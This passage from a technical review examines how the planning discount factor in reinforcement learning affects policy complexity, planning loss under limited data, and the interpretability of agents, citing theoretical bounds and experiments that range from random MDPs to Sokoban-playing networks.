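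Trained systems usually can't represent every policy. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show that a Blackwell discount factor also exists when the agent has to choose from a restricted, finite set of policies and episodes have a fixed maximum length. They study tasks where the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer. Let $p$ be a policy's chance of success and $L$ its average number of steps when it succeeds. Near γ = 1, its discounted value is approximately

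$$p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

Above the threshold, the best policy therefore has the highest chance of success and, among policies with that chance, the shortest successful path. Below it, a faster policy can be better than a more reliable one. Suppose one policy always succeeds, in three or four steps with equal probability, and another succeeds in two steps 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. The faster policy is better when γ is below about 0.93.

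Ayoub and colleagues applied this to language models that solve mathematics problems, discounting the reward for a correct answer by the number of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text in which a model writes out its working). Responses became substantially shorter, while first-attempt accuracy matched that of models trained without discounting. However, a shorter response need not come from a simpler policy, since the fastest route to cell 9 in the lock requires the longest policy.

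### Simple dynamics, exponentially many pieces

In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) constructed tasks in which the optimal policy's complexity grows exponentially with the mean horizon, $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Both actions shift the digits one place to the left and drop the first, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the first digit is 1. Action 1 also slightly reduces the immediate reward and adds $2^{-H}$ to the new state, which flips its digit in place $H$ and sometimes carries into earlier places. If this changes the digit in place $H$ from 0 to 1, that digit reaches the first place and produces a reward $H$ steps after the action.

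The optimal policy is to take action 1 exactly when digit $H+1$ of the current state is 0. The rules for moving between states have at most three linear pieces per action, but the policy has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, which is 2,048 at γ = 0.9 and about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ at γ = 0.99. Dong and colleagues also prove that any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92 per cent of the optimal reward needs exponentially many pieces.

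A policy's complexity depends heavily on how it is described. A tree that compares the state with thresholds needs 2,048 leaves at γ = 0.9, but a tree that can test a binary digit needs two.

Their theorem doesn't compare different planning discounts on the same task, because the amount that action 1 adds and the fee both change with $H$. In the task built for $H = 10$, the fee is 0.077, and setting a digit to 1 earns a reward of 1 ten steps later, worth $\gamma^{10}$. This exceeds the fee only when $\gamma$ is above 0.774. Above that threshold, the 2,048-piece policy is optimal. Between 0.5 and 0.77, the optimal policy is always to take action 0, which is a single piece. Lowering the planning discount from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore makes the optimal policy far simpler, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 leaves the policy unchanged.

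Dong and colleagues tested whether such complexity arises without careful design by generating random tasks with a horizon of 10 and at most four linear pieces in each action's dynamics. With fully random dynamics, 8.6 per cent of 1,000 tasks had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. With a method that favoured stronger fluctuations, 68.7 per cent had more than 1,000 pieces. They didn't vary the horizon, so the results show that simple dynamics can produce optimal policies with many pieces, but not how the number of pieces depends on γ.

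In one of these tasks, the optimal policy had 765 pieces. DQN didn't find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units and a million trajectories, but adding three steps of lookahead with a learned model produced near-optimal reward. An agent that plans can thus behave in a complicated way without storing a complicated policy, and its model may be shorter to read than a policy that produces the same behavior. Dong and colleagues also checked several simulated robot tasks, and in all of them a sufficiently large network could match the best known performance. The exponential cases may therefore be uncommon in practice.

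### What trained networks show

Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how complicated network policies become during training. They trained networks of 18 sizes with PPO on four simulated locomotion tasks and counted how many boundaries between linear regions the agent crossed. Along the finished policy's path, the count rose by only about 50 per cent over training. The density of regions depended mainly on the number of units in the network and was similar along paths produced by random actions.

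They also trained networks to imitate the finished policies. These networks crossed considerably fewer boundaries, but their trajectories were also shorter. Region counts therefore seem to reflect network size and training method as well as behaviour. Cohan and colleagues didn't vary γ. If learning to run from scratch raises the count by only half, the measure may also be too insensitive to detect the effect of changing γ.

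Park and colleagues suggest that a longer horizon makes the best actions harder to map. They call this aspect of the problem the policy horizon, and it matters even when the learned values are perfect. For a distant goal, the best action can depend on the layout of the whole environment. They propose a policy with two levels, one that picks a nearby subgoal and one that picks actions to reach it. Each level is often much simpler than a single policy for the whole task.

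Park and colleagues' best evidence comes from imitation learning, which uses neither values nor a discount factor. On some of their robot tasks, two-level imitation did significantly better than one-level imitation, a difference that errors in learned values can't explain. In the hardest task, moving eight cubes, it was difficult to succeed at all without shortening the policy horizon. But the comparison measures how well a network learns from data, and two simple levels together need not have a shorter description than one complicated policy. Park and colleagues ran no separate experiment to isolate the complexity of the mapping.

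*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* reports that training on distant goals can make a policy depend less on its goal. The researchers trained policies on recorded behaviour, using later states from the same recordings as goals, and varied how far ahead those goals lay. At test time, a perfect planner gave every policy the same nearby subgoals. Policies trained by imitation were much worse at reaching these subgoals when their training goals had been further away. Policies trained by reinforcement learning were less affected, though the size of the effect depended on the training objective.

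The paper explains this with the mutual information between the action and the goal, given the state. It proves that a goal further ahead never carries more information about the current action, and usually carries less. For example, a robot can place three objects in up to six orders and produce the same final arrangement, so the arrangement doesn't reveal which object it should pick up first. To look for this effect inside the networks, the researchers measured how strongly small changes in the goal and in the state altered the action. The goal's share of this influence was smaller in networks trained on more distant goals, even when they were given nearby goals. The measure is local, as the paper acknowledges, and doesn't estimate mutual information directly.

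A policy that depends less on one of its inputs is simpler by the information measure. Here that input specifies the task, so a low complexity score can be a sign of poor performance.

The same paper gives some evidence that short horizons make individual policies simpler. The researchers trained long-horizon policies to match the state sensitivity of a policy trained only on nearby goals. Success on a task with three cubes rose from 4 to 30 per cent. In the runs they examined, the policy trained this way was sensitive mainly to the cube it was handling at the time, while the original was sensitive to all three. But the experiments varied the distance of training goals, not the planning discount for a fixed reward.

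### A missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied the planning discount on a fixed task and compared the sizes of the trees or networks needed to reproduce the resulting policies equally well. If they don't reproduce the policies equally well, one tree might be smaller than another only because it is a less accurate copy.

Existing tools could run this test on small problems. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) searches for the best policy among trees of a fixed depth and compares the returns at several depths. Its main results use depth 3, on the grounds that such trees are still easy to interpret. Repeating the search at several values of γ would show how deep a tree has to be at each γ to reach, say, 99 per cent of the optimal value. The search could bias the result, because its constraints contain $1/(1-\gamma)$. Such constraints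 tend to loosen as this number grows, so with a time limit (two hours in the paper) the solver might return a worse tree at high γ even if a good small one exists.

The definition of fidelity could also bias the result. At low γ, a tree can pick wrong actions in states far from any reward and lose almost no discounted value. A small tree could therefore be accurate by value but inaccurate by the share of states in which it picks the right action, so an experiment would have to report both measures. It would also need tasks with irregular rewards and tasks with irregular routes, because the corridor and lock examples lead to opposite predictions.

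## What a shorter horizon costs and gains in planning quality

Planning over a shorter horizon than the task requires can help when the model is learned from limited data, because errors in the model build up over the steps of a plan. If the model is accurate, a shorter horizon cannot improve the plan and may make it worse. Jiang and colleagues derived a bound on the planning loss that includes both effects. The planning loss is the value lost, measured at the evaluation discount, by following the policy the planner finds instead of the optimal one.

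### A bound with two terms

Suppose a planner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and estimates the transitions from $n$ samples for each state and action. It then finds the policy that is optimal for this estimated model at a planning discount γ no higher than $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. By Theorem 2 of Jiang and colleagues, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the planning loss in any state is at most

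$$\underbrace{R_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)}_{\text{short-sightedness}} + \underbrace{\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}}_{\text{model error}}$$

Here $|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|$ is the size of the policy class from the paper's Theorem 1. The short-sightedness term shrinks to zero as γ rises to $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, while the model-error term grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

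The short-sightedness term follows from comparing one policy's value at the two discount factors. Raising the discount factor from γ to $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ raises the weight of a reward $k$ steps away from $\gamma^k$ to $\gamma_{\text{eval}}^k$. If every reward were $R_{\max}$, the value would rise by

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(\gamma_{\text{eval}}^k-\gamma^k\right)R_{\max} = R_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

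and no policy's value can rise by more. With an accurate model, the planner's policy is at least as good as any other at the planning discount. Moving to the evaluation discount adds at most this amount to the value of the truly optimal policy and takes nothing away from the planner's policy, so the planner's policy can't fall behind by more than this amount.

For $R_{\max} = 1$, a planning discount of 0.9 and an evaluation discount of 0.99, the term is 100 − 10 = 90, and no policy can earn more than 100. With a planning discount of 0.98, the term is still 50. The delivery robot loses 1.94 by planning with a discount of 0.4 and can't collect more than 3 on average, but the term is 147.5.

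The term overstates the loss for most tasks, but in the worst case the loss comes close to it. Suppose the left branch gives a reward of 1 on each of the first seven steps and nothing afterwards, while the right branch gives nothing for seven steps and then 1 on every later step, forever. At γ = 0.9, left is worth 5.2 and right 4.8, so the planner goes left. At γ = 0.99, left is worth 6.8 and right 93.2, so that choice loses 86. A much better general guarantee therefore has to use more information about the task than the size of its rewards.

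### A three-state example

Lehnert and colleagues illustrate the drawback of a short horizon with a task in which the agent starts in the middle of three states. One action always leads to a state with a reward of 1. The other leads to a state with a reward of 2, but only with probability 0.1; otherwise the agent stays in the middle and can try again. The end states appear to give their reward on every step forever, because the paper's plots for γ = 0.9 show values from about 10 to 14, which are too high to come from a single reward of the size used there.

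The safe action is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Solving the Bellman equation for an agent that keeps trying the risky action gives

$$Q(\text{risky}) = \frac{0.2\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-0.9\gamma)}$$

The risky action is better when $0.2 > 1-0.9\gamma$, or γ > 8/9 (about 0.889), which is the Blackwell discount factor for this task. At an evaluation discount of 0.99, the risky action is worth about 182 and the safe one 99. A planner that uses a discount of 0.88 chooses the safe action and loses 83, almost half the available value, while one that uses 0.89 loses nothing.

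If the end states gave their reward only once, the planner would still switch at the same discount factor, because repeating the rewards multiplies both values by the same factor, $1/(1-\gamma)$. But the loss at 0.99 would be 0.83 instead of 83. The loss from short-sighted planning therefore depends on both whether the planner makes the short-sighted choice and how long the consequences last.

Lehnert and colleagues call a task a long horizon problem if its discount factor is close to 1 and learning with a lower one causes a significant loss. The definition doesn't give a way to predict this loss from the task's rewards and transitions.

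### Tasks where a short horizon does little harm

*On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* looks for such predictors when the planner's model is accurate. Some of its measures depend only on the rewards, some only on the transitions, and some on both. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate one of its bounds, which uses two measures:

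- The value-function variation, κ, is the largest difference in optimal value between any two states at the planning discount. It is small if no state is much better to be in than another.
- The action variation measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next states. Let $d$ be the largest share of probability that a change of action can move to different states (half of the measure as the paper defines it). If actions don't affect what happens next, $d = 0$. If two actions in some state never lead to the same place, $d = 1$.

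The loss from a short horizon is then at most

$$\frac{d\,\kappa\,(\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma)}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})\,(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}(1-d))}$$

The bound comes from following the short-horizon and long-horizon policies from the same state. After $k$ steps, their state distributions differ in at most a share $1-(1-d)^k$ of the probability, and each unit of that share adds at most κ to the loss. Summing these losses over all steps, weighted by the evaluation discount, gives the bound.

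In the three-state task with a planning discount of 0.88, $d$ is 1 and κ is 9.3, so this bound is 103. The short-sightedness term of Theorem 2 is 183, and the true loss is 83.

At $d = 0$ the bound is zero, and an agent that considers only immediate rewards is optimal. Lefebvre and Durand's example is a recommender system whose later recommendations don't depend on earlier ones. But $d$ has to be very small to lower the bound much. At an evaluation discount of 0.99, reducing $d$ from 1 to 0.01 only halves the bound, because even a 1 per cent influence per step can add up over a hundred steps. Reducing κ lowers the bound in direct proportion. Short horizons are therefore safest where states have similar values, for example because the agent can quickly recover from any mistake.

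Lefebvre and Durand tighten the bound by measuring the influence of actions only in states where the short-horizon and long-horizon policies disagree. The bound is then zero above the Blackwell discount factor, as it should be, but calculating it requires knowing both policies.

By contrast, a low planning discount is a poor choice when rewards are sparse and distant, even if data are scarce, unless the designer adds intermediate rewards. Suppose an agent can either wait 50 steps for a reward of 1 or take 0.01 now and end the task. The distant reward is worth 0.605 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.005 at γ = 0.9, so an agent that plans at 0.9 takes the 0.01 and loses almost 0.6. As in the earlier lone-reward example, a small error in a learned model can have the same effect, because at γ = 0.9 a falsely predicted nearby reward of 0.006 is enough to outweigh the distant one.

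### How errors in the model mislead a planner

The model-error term of Theorem 2 comes from a four-step argument:

1. The planner picks the policy that looks best in its model. The model may overrate this policy and underrate the best one, so the loss is at most twice the largest error in the value of any policy in the class.
2. An error in predicting one step recurs at every later step, so the error in a policy's value is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest one-step error.
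3. A one-step prediction averages $n$ sampled values, each between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far such an average is likely to be from the truth.
4. The limit has to hold for every state, action and policy in the class at once, which brings the size of the class into the logarithm.

Steps 2 and 3 each contribute a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 divides the model-error term by 100 even if the policy class stays the same. With 10 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, shrinking the class from all 1,024 policies to one reduces the term by only 30 per cent. With 1,000 states, shrinking the class from all policies to one would divide the term by about 8. Jiang and colleagues present the planning horizon as a control on the complexity of the policy class, but in their bound most of the benefit of a short horizon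 comes from smaller values and less accumulated error.

The planning discount that gives the best guarantee is easy to find if we treat the logarithm as a constant $L$. Write $H$ for the mean horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bound, as a multiple of $R_{\max}$, is then a constant minus $H$ plus $2H^2\sqrt{L/2n}$, which is lowest at

$$H = \sqrt{\frac{n}{8L}}$$

as long as this lies between 1 and the mean horizon of the evaluation discount. Doubling the planning horizon therefore calls for four times as much data.

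*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam and colleagues, 2018) plots the full bound for random problems with 10 states, 2 actions and an evaluation discount of 0.99. The paper reports that an intermediate discount factor gives the best guarantee only between about 50,000 and 900,000 samples per state and action, with γ = 0 best below that range and γ = 0.99 best above it. Calculating the bound from the formula gives the same upper limit but a lower limit of roughly 100 samples. The guarantee is very weak across the range. At 5,000 samples, the best planning discount is about 0.88, and the bound on the loss is about 96 out of a possible 100. At the upper limit, the bound is still 50. Theorem 2 therefore explains why the best horizon should grow with the amount of data, but designers can't use it to choose a discount factor.

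### Experiments with limited data

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems like those in the policy-counting simulation described earlier, with 10 states, 2 actions and an evaluation discount of 0.99. Each data set contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions, which gave an average of 2.5 to 25 samples per state-action pair. For each problem and number of runs, they generated 1,000 data sets, estimated a model from each, and planned at discount factors from 0 to 0.99.

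The loss was U-shaped in the planning discount factor, and its lowest point moved towards higher discount factors as the data increased. Averaged over all problems and data sets, the best planning discount factor stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, which corresponds to a mean horizon of less than three steps in a task evaluated over a hundred steps. The best discount factor also rose with the amount of data in almost every individual problem, so the trend wasn't just an effect of averaging.

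A related experiment, with 2 to 20 samples for each state and action, shows why long horizons did worse. As γ rose, the chosen policy's value in the estimated model kept improving, but its value in the real task improved and then declined. This is the usual sign of overfitting, where a method fits noise in its data and does worse on new data.

These random problems favour short horizons because the agent soon ends up in similar states whatever it does, so short-sighted choices lose little value. Values were roughly 70 to 80, and average losses were at most about 4 for the discount factors compared. In the three-state task, the short-sighted choice gives up almost half the value, so a planning discount of 0.5 being best in the random problems is no reason to use it elsewhere.

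Jiang and colleagues also tried choosing the discount factor by cross-validation. They split the data into three parts, planned with a model estimated from two of them, and scored the policy at the evaluation discount in a model estimated from the third. Across 10,000 random problems, none of the fixed discount factors they compared (0.3, 0.6 and 0.99) was best for every amount of data, but cross-validation came close to the best of them for each amount. They warn that the scores are biased when the third part is small, because a model built from few samples looks less random than the real task and can make short-sighted policies seem better than they are.

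A planner with a perfect simulator can face the same problem if it doesn't have time to run enough simulations. Jiang and colleagues tested this with UCT, a tree-search algorithm, on RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover has to find out which rocks are worth sampling. They gave UCT 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision and varied how many steps ahead it searched. An intermediate depth of at most 20 steps always earned the most reward, although episodes usually lasted hundreds of steps. The best depth increased with the number of simulations. A deeper search spreads the same number of simulations over many more possible futures, so its estimates of each are less accurate.

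### Restraining the planner without changing the discount factor

Arumugam and colleagues reproduced the U-shaped curve and then tried two other ways to prevent overfitting. In the first, they kept the discount factor at 0.99 and planned as if a random action would replace the chosen one with probability ε at every step. An intermediate ε worked best, and the best ε fell as the data increased, nearly mirroring the results for the discount factor.

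They suggest that random actions may shorten the effective horizon, since a plan that random actions keep interrupting can't rely on distant rewards. Their formulas support this. They prove that an accurate planner restricted in this way loses at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))}$$

Apart from a factor of γ, this equals the short-sightedness term for a planning discount of $\gamma(1-\varepsilon)$. At γ = 0.99, a 10 per cent chance of a random action therefore gives about the same bound as lowering the discount factor to 0.891.

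Their other method restricted the size of the policy. They trained a neural network to predict the dynamics of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, from 40,000 recorded episodes. They then trained policies inside this model, using networks with one hidden layer of 1 to 2,000 units. Larger policies kept doing better in the learned model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in Lunar Lander itself.

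Limiting the number of hidden units is a more direct way to get a simple policy than lowering γ, since it restricts the policy's size without giving distant rewards less weight. The experiment also shows that this can improve performance when the model is inaccurate. However, Arumugam and colleagues didn't vary the discount factor and the network size on the same task, so the results don't show which works better. The number of hidden units limits how complex a policy can be, but it doesn't measure how complex a particular policy is.

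### A lower discount factor as a penalty

Some agents learn values directly from experience, without a model. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what a lower discount factor does in temporal-difference learning, a family of such methods. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the simplest version changes its estimate $V(s)$ in proportion to the difference $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. Rearranging this difference gives

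$$r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}\left[\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}{\gamma}\,r + \gamma_{\text{eval}}V(s') - V(s) - \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{\gamma}\,V(s)\right]$$

The brackets contain the ordinary update for the *evaluation* discount, with slightly larger rewards and one extra term that pulls $V(s)$ towards zero. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 gives this pull a strength of 10 per cent of $V(s)$, and lowering it to 0.5 gives 98 per cent. The pull is exactly what results from adding a penalty of

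$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{2\gamma}\,V(s)^2$$

to the quantity that the algorithm minimises. The factor in front of the brackets only changes the learning rate. Lowering γ is therefore a form of regularization, the general name for penalties that discourage a method from fitting its data too closely. Here the penalty discourages large value estimates.

A more common method, L2 regularization, penalises the square of each parameter. If the agent stores a separate value for each state and visits all states equally often, this penalty and the one from discounting are the same apart from the scaling of rewards and learning rate. If it visits some states more often, the discounting penalty is larger for those states.

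To find out when the penalty helps, Amit and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 random 4 × 4 grid tasks with an evaluation discount of 0.99. A lower discount factor made value estimates much more accurate when data were scarce, and L2 regularization helped about as much. Lower discount factors were also more useful when the data covered all states about evenly, and when the agent moved slowly between different parts of the grid. Such an agent sees less of the task in a given number of steps, so its data are less representative and its estimates need more regularization.

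Slow mixing can also make a short horizon more harmful. Amit and colleagues cite a result by Kakade (2001) that a lower discount factor introduces less bias in tasks that mix quickly, meaning that the starting state soon has little effect on which state the agent is in. Fast mixing reduces both the harm and the benefit of a short horizon, so knowing how fast a task mixes isn't enough to decide whether to use one.

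They also trained TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored it by undiscounted reward. With all 200,000 steps, the best discount factor was around 0.99. With fewer steps, lower discount factors generally did better, although the effect varied widely between robots. L2 regularization helped more than a lower discount factor in some cases and less in others. In a grid-task experiment, combining the two methods worked considerably better than using either alone.

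### The same discount for well-known and little-known states

Amit and colleagues point out that the penalty's dependence on how often the agent visits each state is a weakness. States with little data need the most regularization but get the smallest penalty, and states without data get none. Rathnam and colleagues (2023) also object that discount regularization acts unevenly across states.

A planner with a learned model has a similar problem. Planning at γ = 0.9 is equivalent to planning at 0.99 in a model where every transition has an additional 9.1 per cent chance of ending the task, since 0.99 × 0.909 = 0.9. This amounts to adding one imaginary observation of the task ending for an action the agent has tried 10 times, and 100 for an action it has tried 1,000 times, even though the second action's transitions are already well known. A sensible correction for limited data would lose influence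 as real observations accumulate.

One alternative is to set the strength of the correction separately for each state and action. The method of Khetarpal and colleagues, which handles a series of related tasks, does something like this. It estimates each transition probability as a weighted average of what the agent has seen in the current task and what it saw in earlier tasks. In task number $t$, the weight on earlier tasks is

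$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{\sigma^2(1+1/t)\,m+1}$$

where $m$ is the number of samples for each state and action in the current task and σ measures how much the transition varies between tasks. The weight falls as samples accumulate, and in their experiments it differed between states and actions because σ did. Unlike a lower discount factor, this correction improves the model itself and leaves the planner free to look further ahead.

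### Longer horizons as experience grows

Khetarpal and colleagues found that the best planning discount increased as the agent gained experience. They gave the agent 15 closely related tasks, each with 10 states, 2 actions and only five samples per state and action. At an evaluation discount of 0.99, the best planning discount was below 0.5 after a few tasks and above 0.7 by the end. When the tasks had little in common, earlier experience hardly helped, and the best planning discount stayed around 0.5.

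Their bound on the average planning loss contains the same short-sightedness term as Theorem 2. The model-error term shrinks as the number of tasks increases, and faster when the tasks are more alike. If all tasks are identical, $T$ tasks with $m$ samples each are as good as one task with $mT$ samples. Khetarpal and colleagues replaced the size of the policy class with a cruder factor, the number of states, and the bound can still be lowest at an intermediate discount factor. A short horizon can therefore be worthwhile in theory even when the analysis doesn't use the number of possible policies.

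They also tested two rules for raising γ automatically. One adapts a schedule from earlier work on agents that learn without end, and sets $\gamma = 1 - 1/N^{1/5}$, where $N$ grows with the effective amount of data. The other adds a starting value to increases derived from the shape of their bound. Both rules gave much lower losses than a fixed γ of 0.99, and the second also beat the best fixed γ chosen in hindsight. But they picked its starting value, between 0.25 and 0.5, to match the values of γ that had already worked best on similar problems, so a designer facing a new kind of task would have to find the starting value by trial and error.

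### When the agent can't see the full state

Lefebvre and Durand argue that short horizons become more attractive under partial observability, when the agent doesn't know exactly which state it is in. They generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states and merged the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 groups, so that the agent saw only the current group. With fewer groups, the Blackwell discount factor tended to be lower, and an accurate planner lost less value by using a short horizon. With a single group, all situations look the same to the agent, so planning ahead gives it no advantage and γ = 0 is optimal.

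They explain this with the two measures from the structural bound. An agent that can't tell several states apart has to work with averages over them, which differ less than the individual states do. They prove that the action variation, as the agent experiences it, is never larger than in the fully visible task. The value-function variation was usually smaller too, but at high discount factors it was sometimes larger.

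In a deep reinforcement learning test, PPO agents were trained to balance a pole on a moving cart, with random noise added to their sensor readings. The test used three noise levels and five discount factors from 0 to 0.98, with ten agents for each combination. Without noise, agents with the highest discount factor earned the most reward. With moderate noise, some agents with lower discount factors did better than those trained at 0.98. With heavy noise, none of the agents learned the task.

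In the random problems, the agent responded only to its latest observation and could not learn more about the hidden state. Many real agents can remember what they have seen, or take a measurement before they act. In two of the tasks in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, lower discount factors kept agents from benefiting from such measurements. Partial observability therefore favours a short horizon when the agent cannot obtain the missing information, and a long one when it can take a few steps to obtain it.

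## Whether a short-horizon agent is easier to understand

The last step of the argument is that people find a short-horizon agent easier to understand. An inspector may want to predict the agent's next action, explain why the agent chose it, or find the computation inside the network that produced it. A short horizon can make explanations much easier to check. Its effect on prediction and finding the computation is less clear, and nobody seems to have measured any of the three at different discount factors.

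### Predicting, explaining and finding the computation

Someone who has seen the delivery robot turn left at the fork a hundred times can predict that it will turn left again without knowing about the parcels. To explain the turn, an inspector has to identify the reward the robot expected and what it gave up by not going right. To find the computation behind the turn, the inspector has to locate the parts of the network that represent the parcel and the door, and show that changing them changes which way the robot turns.

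Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. He distinguishes the size of a model from the amount of computation needed for one output. For example, a balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, but each decision uses only ten of them. Lipton wrote mainly about models that learn from labelled examples, but the definition also fits a policy, which takes a state as input and outputs an action. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

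Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that nobody can work through a very large number of simple rules in their head. With the earlier patternless policy over 1,000 states, which was optimal at γ = 0, looking up one action is quick, but no one can hold the whole table in mind, and the table doesn't include reasons for its entries.

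An explanation can also be useful without describing the computation. Lipton gives the example of people, who can explain their decisions even though their explanations probably don't describe how their brains work.

### The case for a short horizon

If an agent has γ = 0.5 and its rewards lie between 0 and 1, rewards after the first seven steps can add at most 0.016 to the value of an action. As shown earlier, an explanation of the agent's choice can therefore leave out later steps if the chosen action is ahead by more than 0.016 over the first seven.

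A short horizon also keeps the number of possible futures small. If chance has two possible outcomes at every step, seven steps give $2^7 = 128$ futures, which an inspector could check in about two minutes at one second each. At γ = 0.9, the ε-horizon (with ε set to 1 per cent of the total weight) is 44 steps. That gives about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ futures, which would take more than half a million years to check at the same rate. At γ = 0.99, there are about $10^{138}$ futures.

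Short forecasts are also easier to test. Suppose someone claims that the agent went left to reach a reward, and that each step has a 95 per cent chance of going as expected. If the reward is seven steps away, the forecast comes true in 70 per cent of runs, so a few failures in a row are good evidence against the claim. If the reward is 44 steps away, the forecast comes true in 10 per cent of runs, so failures are normal even when the claim is correct.

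Finally, a short horizon limits the motives an agent can have, so an inspector has less reason to worry that it is accepting a loss now for a large gain much later. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps is worth about $10^{-30}$, which can't make up for any noticeable loss.

These advantages are greatest in tasks with frequent rewards. In the earlier example, where the only reward is 50 steps away, an explanation limited to seven steps would leave out the reason for the choice.

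### Summaries, goals and perception

Counting possible futures exaggerates how hard a long-horizon agent is to understand, because people summarise futures instead of listing them. "The robot pushes until the door opens" covers infinitely many futures in one sentence. If only the number of successes matters, 44 steps with two outcomes each lead to just 45 different totals. Methods that split a value by when its rewards arrive, covered in the next section, are another kind of summary. Different futures can also reach the same state. On a grid of 100 cells, an agent's position over 44 steps involves at most 4,400 combinations of cell and time. The count is a better guide when different futures never reach the same state, as when a language model adds words to a text.

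A long-range goal can also be the shortest explanation of what an agent does. In the nine-cell corridor, "it is heading for cell 9" explains every move of the agent with γ = 0.9. Each move of the agent with γ = 0 has an equally short explanation ("this move earns 1"), but understanding its behaviour as a whole requires the entire reward table. A short horizon therefore helps more with explaining single actions than a whole policy.

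However, an explanation in terms of a goal can fit an agent's behaviour and still be wrong. An agent that always moves right may be heading for cell 9, or it may move right whatever the rewards are. To find out which, an inspector has to change something, such as the position of the large reward, and see whether the behaviour changes. This test can take longer when the goal is further away, so explanations of short-horizon agents are still easier to check.

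Lowering γ does not simplify what the agent has to perceive. A fruit-picking robot with γ = 0 still has to recognise ripe fruit in a camera image, and the part of the network that does this may be the hardest to understand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out that deep reinforcement learning often works with raw data or enormous state spaces. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) measured interpretability by the size of a policy and the time it takes to compute an action, which closely match Lipton's two aspects of simulatability. When the researchers tried to predict these measures from the properties of each task, the number of state dimensions was decisive for whether a good policy was interpretable. Lowering γ does not change that number.

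Some older work on trained agents examines which parts of an observation influence their behaviour, often by highlighting regions of an image. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) places OpenAI's *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) in this group, and avoids such methods because their results can depend on subjective interpretation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports a 2020 argument that highlighted images are suitable for exploring a deep reinforcement learning agent but not for explaining it. Highlighting also doesn't reveal how far ahead an agent plans, because it shows what the agent responds to now.

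No published study seems to have compared agents trained at different discount factors, either by testing users or by applying a measure of interpretability. According to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), there is also no specific protocol for measuring simulatability, which researchers judge by whether people can reproduce a model's output with reasonable accuracy in a reasonable time. The paper's own survey asked people multiple-choice questions about the output of formulas and about what happens when one variable changes.

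A similar survey could show people recordings of each agent and ask them to predict what it would do in new states or if a reward moved. The agents would have to perform about equally well, since otherwise people might find one easier to predict just because it does less.

### Plans inside Sokoban-playing networks

The most detailed evidence about planning inside trained agents comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two research groups studied a network called DRC, which has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, so it had to learn any planning during training.

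Bush and colleagues trained their network at γ = 0.97, and it solved 97.3 per cent of new puzzles. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to look for plans. For each square, a probe predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. On the four directions, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.93 (1 is perfect), depending on the direction and layer. Probes given only the contents of the square scored 0 on three directions and 0.31 on the fourth.

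A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the agent's plan changed its behaviour. They built puzzles with a short and a long route and altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one the agent would never take. When the routes were for the agent itself, it solved the puzzle by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent after random changes of similar size. When the routes were for a box, the figures were 56 to 81 per cent and 4 to 32 per cent.

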